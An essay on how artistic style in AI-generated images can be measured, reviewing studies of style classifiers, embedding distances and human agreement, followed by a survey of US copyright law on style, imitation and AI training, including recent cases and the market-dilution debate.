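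Naming a very famous painter in a prompt still has a strong effect. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four recent image generators, including a version of FLUX, to paint 1,000 neutral scenes in the manner of van Gogh and another 1,000 in that of the Chinese ink painter Qi Baishi. Three volunteers examined every picture. About 55 per cent of the van Gogh pictures had a swirling sky like that of *The Starry Night*, and about 17 per cent had cypresses, though the prompts asked for neither. Around 45 per cent of the Qi Baishi pictures had generic mountains, pines or mist in the background.

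A program could easily assign a set of generated images with swirling skies to van Gogh because of the skies. It is doubtful that this makes the set a good imitation, since van Gogh painted many pictures without a swirling sky, including the still lifes he made in Paris. Judging imitations by recognisability favours generators that repeat an artist's most famous motifs, even where the artist would not have used them.

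None of these studies repeated the 372-artist test on current generators, so the 20 per cent figure has no direct update. The closest is Frochte's smaller test, where the results depended mostly on whether the score could identify the artist's own works.

Users can also show a generator the work they want it to imitate. In *Back to Back with a Copy*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini three works by each of twelve contemporary artists and asked for two pastiches of each. The artists rated how far they recognised their own artistic language in the pastiches, from 1 to 10. The average was 4.99, slightly below the middle of the scale but 1.41 points higher than for the ChatGPT pastiches in the same group's earlier study, *The Art That Poses Back* (2026). The ratings varied widely between artists.

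Some pastiches resembled other artists' work. Ion Grigorescu thought that one pastiche of his work looked like Egon Schiele and was "closer to forgery than to *pastiche*". In the earlier study, ChatGPT put a version of one of Grigorescu's works into a pastiche of Philip Patkowitsch. Patkowitsch complained that Gemini, by contrast, had used parts of his own original image. A recogniser might well count that as a successful imitation of his style, even though Gemini had copied a particular work.

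### A tight cluster far from all others

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, use distances between pictures instead of a classifier. Their question is whether a set of AI-generated works has a unique style of its own, and their answer is that it does if the works form a tight cluster in an embedding space, far from everyone else's. If a₁ to aₙ are the embeddings of the works and h is the embedding of any human artist's work, the two conditions are

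(1/n²) × Σᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² ≤ 0.60²

‖aᵢ − h‖ ≥ 0.25 for every i and every h

The first limits the average squared distance between the works. The second requires every one of them to be at least 0.25 away from every human work in the reference set. (A third condition, which asks whether the pictures match their prompts, has more to do with authorship than with style.)

Jia and colleagues use embeddings of length 1, for which the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. In the earlier example of two-number embeddings, the new picture had a similarity of 0.96 to artist A's painting and about 0.97 to artist B's. The corresponding distances are 0.283 and 0.248, so the picture counts as different from A's work but not from B's.

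The thresholds are looser than "tight" and "far" suggest. Works in a valid cluster can typically be 0.60 apart, yet a human artist's picture may be 0.25 from one of them. A set could therefore qualify as a unique style even if some of its works were closer to another artist's than to each other. It would be easy to also require the gap to exceed the spread, much as the discrimination gap does.

The second condition is also strict in that a single nearby work disqualifies the whole set, so adding human works can only make it harder to satisfy. Jia and colleagues compiled 364,297 works by 2,785 artists, including 672 film and game illustrators and 593 picture-book artists. Collections like WikiArt mostly lack these two groups, who are more likely to compete with a generated book cover. But Jia and colleagues kept only artists who dominated a cluster of their own, and leaving out those who resemble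 other artists makes it easier for a new style to look unique.

We could reverse the definition and say that a generated picture imitates an artist if it lies within 0.25 of one of the artist's works. That would mostly identify near copies. A cover with a new subject could have the artist's palette and way of drawing hands and still be more than 0.25 from all of the artist's works.

### What makes the artist recognisable

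The recognisability argument assumes that whatever identifies the artist is part of the artist's style. But a network may recognise an artist partly by the subject, the medium or a museum's lighting. Moayeri and colleagues tested DeepMatch on pictures from the same website as its training pictures, so such cues could have contributed to the 89.3 per cent.

These shortcuts could distort the results for generated pictures in opposite directions. A network that relied on a museum's lighting would miss real imitations, because a generator probably doesn't reproduce that lighting. A network that relied on subject would count too many pictures as imitations, because the prompts used the artists' own titles.

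Recognisability is also a poor guide to general style. In *Style or Signature?*, a program named the right painter for 90 per cent of Arshile Gorky's works when it could compare them with his others. Without his other works, it placed only 20 per cent of them in his movement, Abstract Expressionism. Pollock and Rothko are also easy to recognise, but the program placed all their works correctly. Across all 32 artists, there was almost no correlation between how recognisable painters were and how well the program placed their works in a movement.

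The result also depends on which artists are on the list. If a fifth painter in the tag example also put women in muted living rooms, A would lose the signature even though A's own work hadn't changed. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding artists who are very similar to the one making the complaint. DeepMatch also has to match every picture to an artist on its list, so it will attribute an imitation of an unlisted illustrator to someone else. If it attributes enough pictures to the same artist, the test will identify the wrong person as the one copied.

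The network failed to recognise about 40 of the 372 artists from their own works. Palma il Giovane, a Venetian painter, was hard to distinguish from other painters of the Italian Renaissance. The network couldn't reliably tell the American painter Jamie Wyeth's works from those of his father, Andrew. Moayeri and colleagues say it is hard to accuse a generator of copying such a style, because the style is ill-defined.

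Even if recognisable works show that an artist has a unique style, it doesn't follow that unrecognisable works show the artist has none. Jamie Wyeth has a manner of painting that someone could imitate, and by Wollheim's account it is his own if it comes from his own habits, however much it looks like his father's. But he can't show from the pictures alone that an imitator took it from him. If a generator imitated him perfectly, DeepMatch would probably attribute the images to his father.

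## Whether the measures agree with people

Of the measures described so far, one can't separate Levitan from Shishkin and another confuses Jamie Wyeth with his father. How much this counts against them depends on whether people do any better. If readers disagree about whether the book cover looks like the painter's work, a program whose answer differs from some of theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

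### How far people agree with one another

Counting how often two people give the same answer overstates their agreement, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people judge which picture in each of 100 pairs is closer in style to a particular Monet, and they agree on 80 pairs. If each picks the left picture half the time, guessing would produce 50 agreements, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If they instead sort 100 paintings into five movements, using each label equally often, and again agree on 80, guessing would produce only 20 agreements, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

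In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, six art historians named the style of 50 works, ten from each of five styles. Their Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.52. If they used the five labels about equally often, two of them would give the same work the same label about 62 per cent of the time. This may slightly overstate their agreement, since they saw each work with a program's guess at its style, which could have made their answers more alike.

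The historians agreed with WikiArt's labels about as well as with each other, with an average kappa of 0.55, and they noted that its Romanticism and Realism categories overlap. A program scored against those labels can therefore be marked wrong on paintings that experts would argue about. This evidence all concerns general style, but the editor needs to know about individual style.

Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question about single works in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*. They had each of 12 methods repaint six photographs in the style of each of 12 artworks, from an ancient Egyptian relief to Picasso's *Guernica*, producing 864 pictures. Participants compared two pictures at a time and chose which better captured the style of its artwork and which better preserved the content of its photograph. After excluding people who failed attention checks,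 the study had 34,608 votes from 264 participants.

In about half the comparisons, both pictures came from the same photograph and artwork. In the others they came from different ones, so a participant might have to decide whether one picture was closer to its Hokusai than the other was to its Rembrandt. Other people repeated a random sample of the comparisons. The percentages in the table are rough conversions that assume guessing would produce agreement half the time.

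| Question | Same photograph and artwork | Different photographs or artworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which better preserves the content? | kappa 0.663 (83% agreement) | kappa 0.515 (76%) |
| Which better captures the style? | kappa 0.547 (77%) | kappa 0.389 (69%) |

People agreed less about style than about content, and less still when the pictures came from different models. They might have agreed even less without training. Before voting, every participant read that style means things like medium, brushstrokes, texture and colour, and had to answer practice questions correctly. The instructions also said that a style shouldn't introduce new objects, so anyone who thinks sunflowers are part of van Gogh's style had to set that view aside.

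### Measures against human rankings

Deng and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking of all 864 pictures. They modeled a random walk from picture to picture, in which a move to a picture is more likely the more often that picture beat the current one. The pictures where the walk spends the most time rank highest. They then checked how well various measures reproduced the style ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

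| Measure | Pictures by one method | Pictures from one photograph | Pictures after one artwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gram loss | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| SRQE, an earlier measure of style transfer | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ASTRA-Score, trained on the votes | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Each figure is an average over the 12 methods, the six photographs or the 12 artworks.

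Gram loss, which compares how often a network's features occur together, does far better in the last column than in the first, probably because its scale depends on the artwork. If every feature in both pictures were twice as strong, the entries of the Gram matrices would be four times as large and the loss 16 times as large, though the pictures would be just as alike in relative terms. So when the loss is used to rank imitations of a Rembrandt against imitations of a Kandinsky, it may mostly rank the two artworks. This problem disappears when all the pictures imitate the same artwork. The 0.47 may still overstate how well the measure agrees with people, because one of the 12 methods was the original one by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, which makes the Gram loss as small as it can, and participants gave its pictures the highest average ranking overall.

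CSD did badly in all three columns. It learned from tags naming artists, media and movements, which did little to teach it which of two repainted photographs better captures the style of a particular canvas. CSD may also respond partly to the subjects of the pictures, such as athletes and a barn. Its low scores are a reason not to use it for judging style transfer, but they don't measure how well it would match people's views on whether a set of pictures looks like Levitan.

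The last row is the most informative. ASTRA-Score describes a picture's style by 1,920 means and standard deviations of a network's features, the same kind of statistics that Huang and Belongie used. Deng and colleagues left that network unchanged and trained only a small add-on, which learned from the votes how much each difference matters. Fairly simple statistics therefore seem to capture much of what people respond to, and the untrained formulas weight them badly. But none of the tests used methods, photographs and artworks that were all new to ASTRA-Score. When the artworks were new, ASTRA-Score had still been trained on other pictures by the same 12 methods, so it could have learned which methods people tend to like.

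### A trained judge and three raters

*StyleJudge* trains a small vision-language model to rate style transfer on a scale from 1 to 10. Before rating a picture, the model sees two examples of a photograph and its successful conversion into the target style. The people behind it compared its ratings with human ratings of 878 pictures in 12 styles, such as watercolour and mosaic. On the 728 pictures in the ten styles used for developing the model, the correlations with the human ratings were:

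| Measure | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Gram loss | 0.041 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.168 |
| StyleJudge | 0.291 |
| The much larger model that trained StyleJudge | 0.327 |
| LPIPS, scored so that staying close to the photograph is good | −0.404 |

StyleJudge accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the human ratings, a share found by squaring its correlation with them. The correlation was 0.381 on the 150 pictures in two styles StyleJudge hadn't seen in training.

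The LPIPS result shows that the ratings mostly recorded how much each picture had changed from the original photograph. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and here it compared each result with the original, without using the requested style. Its correlation with the ratings was still about 0.405, higher than StyleJudge's. This happened because 643 of the 878 pictures came from strips in which a photograph gradually turns into a stylised picture, and people gave higher ratings to pictures further along the strip. A program can detect how far along a picture is without being able to tell a watercolour from a mosaic.

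The ratings are also weak. They came from three members of the project team with no art training, and only one of them rated each picture. StyleJudge's correlation with the ratings was 0.333 for the person who rated the most pictures, but only 0.124 and 0.109 for the other two. In an earlier pilot, two people rated the same 50 pictures, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

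A low correlation can come from noisy ratings as well as from a poor measure. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, even a measure that captured their shared judgement perfectly would have a correlation of only √r with one person's ratings. If r is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, and StyleJudge's 0.291 is more than half of that. This is only a rough guide, because the pilot used different pictures. Gram loss, at 0.041, would be close to useless under any plausible ceiling.

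The same caution applies to CSD's score of 0.54 on game textures in *World Editing*. There were only 40 textures, and the reported rates imply that a majority of the nine raters accepted 26 and rejected 11, with the rest presumably tied. With so few textures, random guessing would often score 0.1 above or below 0.5. CSD's score is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the 0.66 of the rival measure, TPIPS, might be partly luck too. The raters also agreed poorly with each other, at 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa.

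### Does CLIP see art as people do?

In one study, people's ratings agreed well with each other, but CLIP's scores matched them less closely. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* used 953 pictures that 12 image generators had made in historical styles, and compared people's ratings of how well each picture followed its prompt with CLIP's similarity between picture and prompt. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.44, depending on the version of CLIP, whereas the ratings of different people had an average correlation of about 0.7.

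This gap reflects more than style, since people were rating subject, style and technical quality together. One prompt asked for a fight between two knights, and a generator drew only one. People marked the picture down, but CLIP's score apparently didn't reflect the missing knight. Combining CLIP's score with people's separate ratings of visible defects, such as extra fingers, raised the best correlation to 0.50.

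The study also tested style by itself on paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The best version of CLIP chose the museum's style label first for 46 per cent of the works, and had it among its top five guesses for 83 per cent. Many of its errors were between neighbouring styles, such as Baroque and Rococo or Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, which historians might also find hard to separate. But CLIP tended to give similar embeddings to works with the same subject in different styles, and it labelled many works of other styles "Academic".

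A program can label a style correctly for odd reasons. When the six historians examined 75 of the visual features that had most influenced a program's choices, they found 22 irrelevant to the style it had named. The program correctly called Dante Gabriel Rossetti's *The Garland* Romantic, for instance, partly because of a feature that mainly picked out black-and-white prints by Gustave Doré. The historians saw the connection only after considering the other features the program had used. A reason like that wouldn't help an editor much in justifying a verdict to a painter.

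### Five measures and twelve artists

Artists have the strongest claim to know their own style. *The Art That Poses Back*, the study of ChatGPT's pastiches of twelve contemporary artists, used five networks to measure the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each original and its two pastiches.

| Network | What it responds to, according to the study | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
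| AdaIN-Style | Texture and colour | 0.063 |
| CLIP | Concept | 0.197 |
| ResNet50-Style | Artistic style | 0.454 |
| DINOv2 | Fine visual detail | 0.463 |
| VGG19 | Overall perceptual features | 0.674 |

The study concludes that ChatGPT copied texture and colour very well and composition badly. That may be true, but these averages don't establish it, because each network has its own scale. AdaIN-Style describes a picture by means and standard deviations that are never negative, so even unrelated pictures will tend to score as similar. To compare the networks, we would need to know how far apart each one places two works by different artists, but the study measured only originals and their own pastiches.

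The correlations between the networks are more useful because they don't depend on scale. They ranged from 0.54 to 0.60, so any two networks shared only about a third of their variation. An editor who used several of them could easily find that a disputed cover was the closest to the painter's work according to one network but not another.

The artists rated how far they recognised their own artistic language in the pastiches at 3.58 out of 10 on average. The study converts this to a distance of 0.642 and reports a perfect match with VGG19's 0.648. The match is an accident of the conversion, because the artists' scale started at 1, and counting a rating of 1 as the greatest possible distance gives 0.713. VGG19's 0.648 also covers only the first pastiche of each work, and the average for both is 0.674. More importantly, even equal averages wouldn't show whether the network and the artists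 preferred the same pastiches, which the study could have checked by comparing their scores artist by artist.

The artists' comments suggest why a single formula would be hard to apply to every artist's style. Tom Chamberlain cares about how a drawing's surface is made. He makes, erases, softens and redraws marks until it looks almost weightless. He found the pastiches too flat, and said they made him "want more hand, more touch". Ion Grigorescu deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* visually incomplete, and ChatGPT filled it in. He thought that only the bed cover had the right spirit. The pastiche might match the painting's palette exactly and still miss the incompleteness he cared about.

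### Poor measures, or nothing single to measure?

These correlations may be low because people share a sense of style that the measures capture badly. Or "style" may cover several kinds of likeness that people weight differently, in which case no single number could match everyone's judgments.

The Deng study supports the first explanation, at least for style transfer. When people compared two versions of the same photograph, both restyled after the same artwork, they agreed on about 77 per cent of choices, and a trained program predicted their rankings far better than the standard measures did. People seem able to keep style apart from content. In 18,747 comparisons where one picture was better on style and the other on content, participants chose the one with the better style as their overall preference 80 per cent of the time.

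But all of those participants had learned the same definition of style beforehand. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, found that people's judgements of similarity change with the aspect they are asked to compare. They showed people three generated images and asked which was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as lighting, colour or the pose of an object. They collected about a million of these judgements, with five people answering each question.

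LPIPS and a similar measure, DreamSim, give the same result whichever respect the images are being compared in. They matched a randomly chosen person's answer 46 and 51 per cent of the time, respectively, against 33 per cent for guessing. The researchers' own measure, TPIPS, takes the respect as a text prompt and reached 65 per cent. The researchers put agreement between people at 67.5 per cent, but their formula can pair a person's vote with itself. Without such pairs, two people agreed about 59 per cent of the time. TPIPS can exceed that because it learns to pick the most popular answer.

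Once someone specifies the respect in which to compare two images, a program can match people's judgments about as well as people match each other's. This supports the second explanation, but it also makes the problem look more manageable, since each kind of likeness may be measurable even if "style" as a whole isn't. However, the images weren't paintings, and TPIPS didn't always keep the kinds of likeness separate. When asked about the number of objects, it gave higher scores to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of different things.

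An experiment could separate the explanations for individual style. It would show several people real pictures by painters with close rivals, such as Levitan and Shishkin, along with generated imitations, and ask which of two pictures is closer to one painter's manner. The same people would answer some of the questions again a few weeks later. They would also compare the pictures on single features, such as palette, brushwork, figure drawing and choice of subject.

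| Same person, asked again | Different people, style as a whole | Different people, one respect at a time | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree | Agree | Agree | People share one judgement, so a measure that departs from it is poor |
| Agree | Disagree | Agree | People see the same likenesses but weight them differently |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | People see different likenesses, and a measure can only match some of them |
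| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | The question is too vague or too hard, and low correlations say little about the measures |

In the second case, the editor could have separate scores for palette, brushwork and subject, but would still have to decide how much each should count. It would also help to compare the judgments of painters, art historians and ordinary readers, since a painter may care most about something that readers of the book never notice. None of the studies here reports asking the same person the same question twice, so we can't yet tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion and how much from people being unsure.

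## Where the law separates style from copying

Readers may disagree about whether the book cover looks like the painter's work, but a US judge can usually decide the painter's complaint without defining style. Copyright protects particular works, so the judge asks whether the cover takes too much from one of the painter's pictures.

### Ideas and expression

US copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea. The Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, concept, process or method, whatever form the author gives it. Someone who has painted an empty room at dusk can stop others from copying that painting, but not from painting their own empty rooms at dusk.

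Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, explained in 1930 why the boundary is hard to find. The author of a play about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry had sued over a film with a similar plot. Hand observed that if we leave out more and more of a play's details, we get increasingly general descriptions. At some point these become ideas that anyone may use, and he thought nobody would ever be able to fix that point.

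Here is such a series for an imaginary canvas by the painter in our example, with the likely legal answer for each level.

| Description | May others copy it? |
| --- | --- |
| The canvas as it stands, line by line | No |
| A woman with long, flat hands at the left of a bare room, lit by a low window on the right, in greys and one patch of ochre | Probably not, if they follow it closely |
| Figures with long, flat hands in bare rooms at dusk, in muted colours | Probably |
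| Quiet domestic scenes | Yes |

An individual style usually belongs at about the third level, because a description has to be fairly general to fit all of a painter's pictures. General styles belong at the fourth or beyond.

To win, the painter has to prove that the publisher (or its generator) copied a work and that the result is substantially similar to that work's protected expression. Courts in New York have traditionally asked whether an ordinary observer who wasn't looking for differences would tend to overlook them.

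Proving imitation is therefore not enough to prove infringement. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, Kaplan (2005) thought that the makers of a beer advertisement had "almost certainly imitated" a photograph of a basketball star, and treated the main question as whether what they had copied was protected. Judge Kaplan held that a photographer's originality can lie in what a picture shows and also in how it shows it, through choices such as angle and lighting. He also doubted that anyone can usefully separate the idea of a photograph from its expression, and left the comparison of the two images to a jury.

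The ordinary meaning of style is close to "how rather than what," so copyright can cover stylistic choices as they appear in one picture, but not an artist's habit of making them.

### Cubist women and a view of New York

The best-known judicial remark about painting in another artist's style comes from *Dave Grossman Designs, Inc. v. Bortin* (Will, 1972), in which a design company sued an Illinois competitor over its products for copyright infringement and unfair competition. Judge Will used Picasso to illustrate the rule that copyright doesn't protect ideas. Picasso could have a copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in the Cubist manner without infringing it, as long as they didn't substantially copy Picasso's specific expression.

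Judge Will was discussing Cubism, a general style that Picasso shared with Braque and others. He had no reason to consider a style particular to one artist, so his remark doesn't settle the matter for every style, although people often quote it as though it did.

Fifteen years later, a New York court did consider one, in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* Saul Steinberg's 1976 cover for *The New Yorker* shows the view west from Manhattan. The court describes four city blocks, drawn in detail, that fill the lower half of the picture. The United States beyond the Hudson is reduced to a brown strip labelled "Jersey" and a green shape with a few rocks and place names. A thin band of blue wash represents the sky. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* shows the view east, past a sketchy Europe to a cluster of Russian buildings on the horizon, with the film's three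 main characters in the foreground.

Stanton (1987), in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, found infringement without a trial. He treated style as one ingredient of expression, and counted it in Steinberg's favour that the poster shared the whimsical, sketchy manner for which Steinberg was known. He also relied on a long list of other similarities:

- Both pictures look down a wide street that crosses two avenues before it reaches a river.
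- Both show about four blocks in detail and become sparser towards the horizon.
- Both have a band of blue wash for the sky and a red line for the horizon.
- Several buildings match in their shapes, windows and ornaments, though some are in different places.
- The lettering is similar, with the same childlike, spiky capitals.

The poster's art director admitted working from Steinberg's picture. Stanton agreed that nobody could own the idea of a New Yorker's self-centred map of the world, but found that Columbia had taken much more.

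Stanton's decision is consistent with Will's remark. Style helped Steinberg because Columbia had also copied the layout and many details of one identifiable picture. If the poster had shown a Moscow apartment in Steinberg's style, most of the similarities on the list would have been absent, and the rest would probably not have been enough to prove infringement.

The disputed book cover is closer to the imaginary Moscow apartment, since it copies no single canvas. A later New York decision makes it hard for the painter to rely on the argument that the cover borrows from many canvases at once. Roger Dean, an artist known for paintings of floating islands, claimed that the film *Avatar* had taken its airborne landmasses, waterfalls and trees from his work. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Dean v. Cameron* (2014), the court compared the film separately with each of 14 works instead of letting him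 combine them. It dismissed the claim and held that he couldn't sue for the imitation of his style or body of work, because copyright protects individual works.

This conflicts with the approach of Moayeri and colleagues, who test sets of pictures. Their program might show that an artist has a recognisable style, but under the reasoning in *Dean* the artist would still have to identify a particular picture that someone had copied.

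### A tattoo of Miles Davis

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses a different version of the similarity test, which may soon change. The tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photographic portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis and tattooed it on a friend. A jury found that the tattoo and the photograph were not substantially similar, and three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict in January 2026.

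Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict* explains that the Ninth Circuit has used the same two-step test for nearly half a century. The extrinsic step compares the protected elements of the two works objectively, often with expert testimony. In the intrinsic step, the jury decides without expert testimony whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in "total concept and feel".

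That phrase comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards. The defendant had copied the cards' short messages, which copyright didn't protect, along with the general character of the drawings and the way the cards combined words and drawings. The court found infringement because the cards felt the same as a whole.

Two of the three judges who upheld the verdict in the tattoo case also asked the full court to reconsider the test. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* (2026) quotes them as calling it "flawed" and "standardless". JD Supra's *Top Gun and all that jazz* reports that Judge Kim Wardlaw mainly objected that "total concept and feel" is hard to reconcile with a statute that denies protection to concepts. Judge Anthony Johnstone thought the intrinsic test had lost much of its legal content over time.

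Their criticism matters for disputes about style because many people use "style" to mean something close to "feel." A jury that follows the instruction literally might find infringement when two pictures share only a mood. It might also excuse a tattooist who traced a photograph, because a tattoo feels different from a print.

On 9 June 2026 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026) notes that this also vacated the January opinion, which is therefore no longer binding. The MPA (2026), which represents the film studios, urged the judges to keep the intrinsic test, arguing that it is familiar and has worked for decades. At the hearing in late September, Sedlik's lawyer asked the judges to end the test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo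 Case*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

If the judges abolish the intrinsic step, more will depend on comparing protected elements one by one, and experts could take part throughout. A program's comparison of two pictures could then have more influence on a verdict. The program would still have to compare the protected elements, and a cosine similarity doesn't distinguish those from unprotected ones.

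### Sobel and Bracha

Legal scholars disagree about the usual summary that copyright doesn't protect style. In *Elements of Style* (2024), Benjamin Sobel argues that it is misleading. An artist's individual choices, such as a muted palette or a low viewpoint, may each be free for anyone to use, but a combination of them can be protected expression. Moayeri and colleagues based their definition of style on a similar idea.

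Under well-established law, copyright can protect an original combination of unprotected elements. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that a compilation of unprotected facts can qualify for copyright if its author selected or arranged them with some originality. The 1970 greeting cards are another example, because copyright protected the combination even though the words were free to use.

In a later case, Richard Satava sued another glass artist, Christopher Lowry, for making sculptures similar to his own. Satava's showed colourful jellyfish that seem to float upright inside a clear glass dome. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him in 2003 and set a demanding standard. It held that a combination of unprotected elements qualifies for copyright protection only if the elements are numerous enough, and their selection and arrangement original enough, to make an original work. Bright colours, an upright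 position and a clear outer layer were too commonplace in glass jellyfish to qualify. Satava could still object to a virtually identical copy, but not to other jellyfish made in the same way.

The signatures that TagMatch finds would often fail this standard. A combination of muted colours, a living room and female figures might be unique to one of 372 artists and still be only three commonplace choices. Copyright also doesn't require a combination to be rare. A work is original if its author created it independently with a little creativity, so two painters who separately arrive at the same combination could each have a copyright in their own pictures.

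Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that style lies outside copyright altogether. One reason to agree with him is that protecting style could harm artists themselves. The wildlife painter Albert Earl Gilbert sold a watercolour of cardinals, together with the copyright, and a few years later painted cardinals for another company. The owner of the first picture claimed infringement, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1978. If the copyright had covered Gilbert's characteristic combination of choices, its buyer might have been able to stop him painting birds in his own manner.

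The judges in that case added that an artist's style affects how easy a picture is to protect. They thought a painter like Monet, whose pictures record impressions of light, could prove copying more easily than one who paints with photographic accuracy, because two accurate pictures of a cardinal are bound to look alike.

The disagreement between Sobel and Bracha depends largely on how precisely we describe the combination. At the second level in the table above, it includes where the woman stands and where the light comes from, and Sobel's argument is strong. In *Steinberg*, for example, a painter's habitual choices counted as part of one picture. At the third level, the combination is a recipe for making any number of new pictures, and the cases mostly support Bracha. A dispute over a cover that copies no single canvas would generally be at the third level.

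### Copies made in training

The US Copyright Office reached the same conclusion in its July 2024 report on digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Many artists had asked for protection against imitation of their style too. The Office acknowledged their concerns but noted that copyright doesn't protect style as a separate element of a work. It recommended leaving style out of a new replica law for now, partly because artists can already use other laws, such as those against passing off.

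Its May 2025 report on training gave style a different role. Developers copy whole works to train a generator, so a copyright claim over training doesn't require showing that any output is similar to those works. The developers' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying that would otherwise infringe. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of the work the defendant used, and the effect on the market for it.

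The Copyright Office argued that the last fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work, covers more than copies that replace the original. A generator can produce works so quickly and in such numbers that they dilute the market for works of the same kind. If thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, for example, people will probably buy fewer of the novels the generator was trained on. The Office added that pictures in an artist's style can harm the artist's market even if none is substantially similar to any particular work.

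Under this theory, an artist wouldn't own a style, but sales lost to stylistic imitations would count against the developer's defence. In our painter's case, the training that made the covers possible might be unlawful even if each cover was lawful by itself.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about market dilution, within days of each other, in cases over books used to train language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup rejected the theory, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it. He expected that generated books might have little effect on the sales of established authors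 but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. If the same is true of pictures, lesser-known illustrators have the strongest claim, and they are also the artists generators imitate least well from a name alone.

Chhabria's remarks about dilution don't bind other judges because the judgment didn't depend on them. The first appeals court to consider AI training also left the theory unsettled. In September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries of legal cases from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to build a competing search tool. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool wasn't generative, that the summaries involved little creativity, and that the two products competed directly. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw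 Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI, but lawyers expect other litigants to test the ruling's reasoning soon.

Market dilution, the theory that competition from similar-looking work counts as harm, is now a central issue in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the Authors Alliance filed a brief against the theory and that 55 other outside parties have joined the argument. The Authors Alliance objects that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", so the theory could also count against a human illustrator who learned by copying a painter's pictures. The Copyright Alliance, which supports the authors and publishers suing OpenAI, argues that market harm does count, that publishers already sell licences for AI training,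 and that OpenAI relies too heavily on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed a middle position, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). Judges would count sales lost because of protected expression in the generator's output, but not sales lost because of genre, facts or "style at a high level of abstraction", however many pictures the generator produced. This is consistent with the rest of copyright law, but the phrase about abstraction brings back Hand's problem. A court would still have to decide whether readers bought the cover for its general mood or for a combination of features specific enough to be protected.

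### Lawsuits over generated pictures

The book cover in our example has a real counterpart. A freelance artist claimed that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown novels from his copyrighted art. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because he hadn't shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, as reported in Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The headline's "for now" suggests that he may be able to try again. Although he alleged that Hachette had used AI, he still had to show that the covers resembled the protected expression in his own pictures.

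*Andersen v. Stability AI*, the leading suit by artists against companies that make image generators, has moved slowly since it began in January 2023. Its plaintiffs now include the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go forward because they were plausible as written, but he did not decide whether the artists had proved them. Under his order of 28 September 2026, summarised in PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and the hearing that could decide the case without a trial is set for 29 September 2027. There is no trial date, and Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow more delays.

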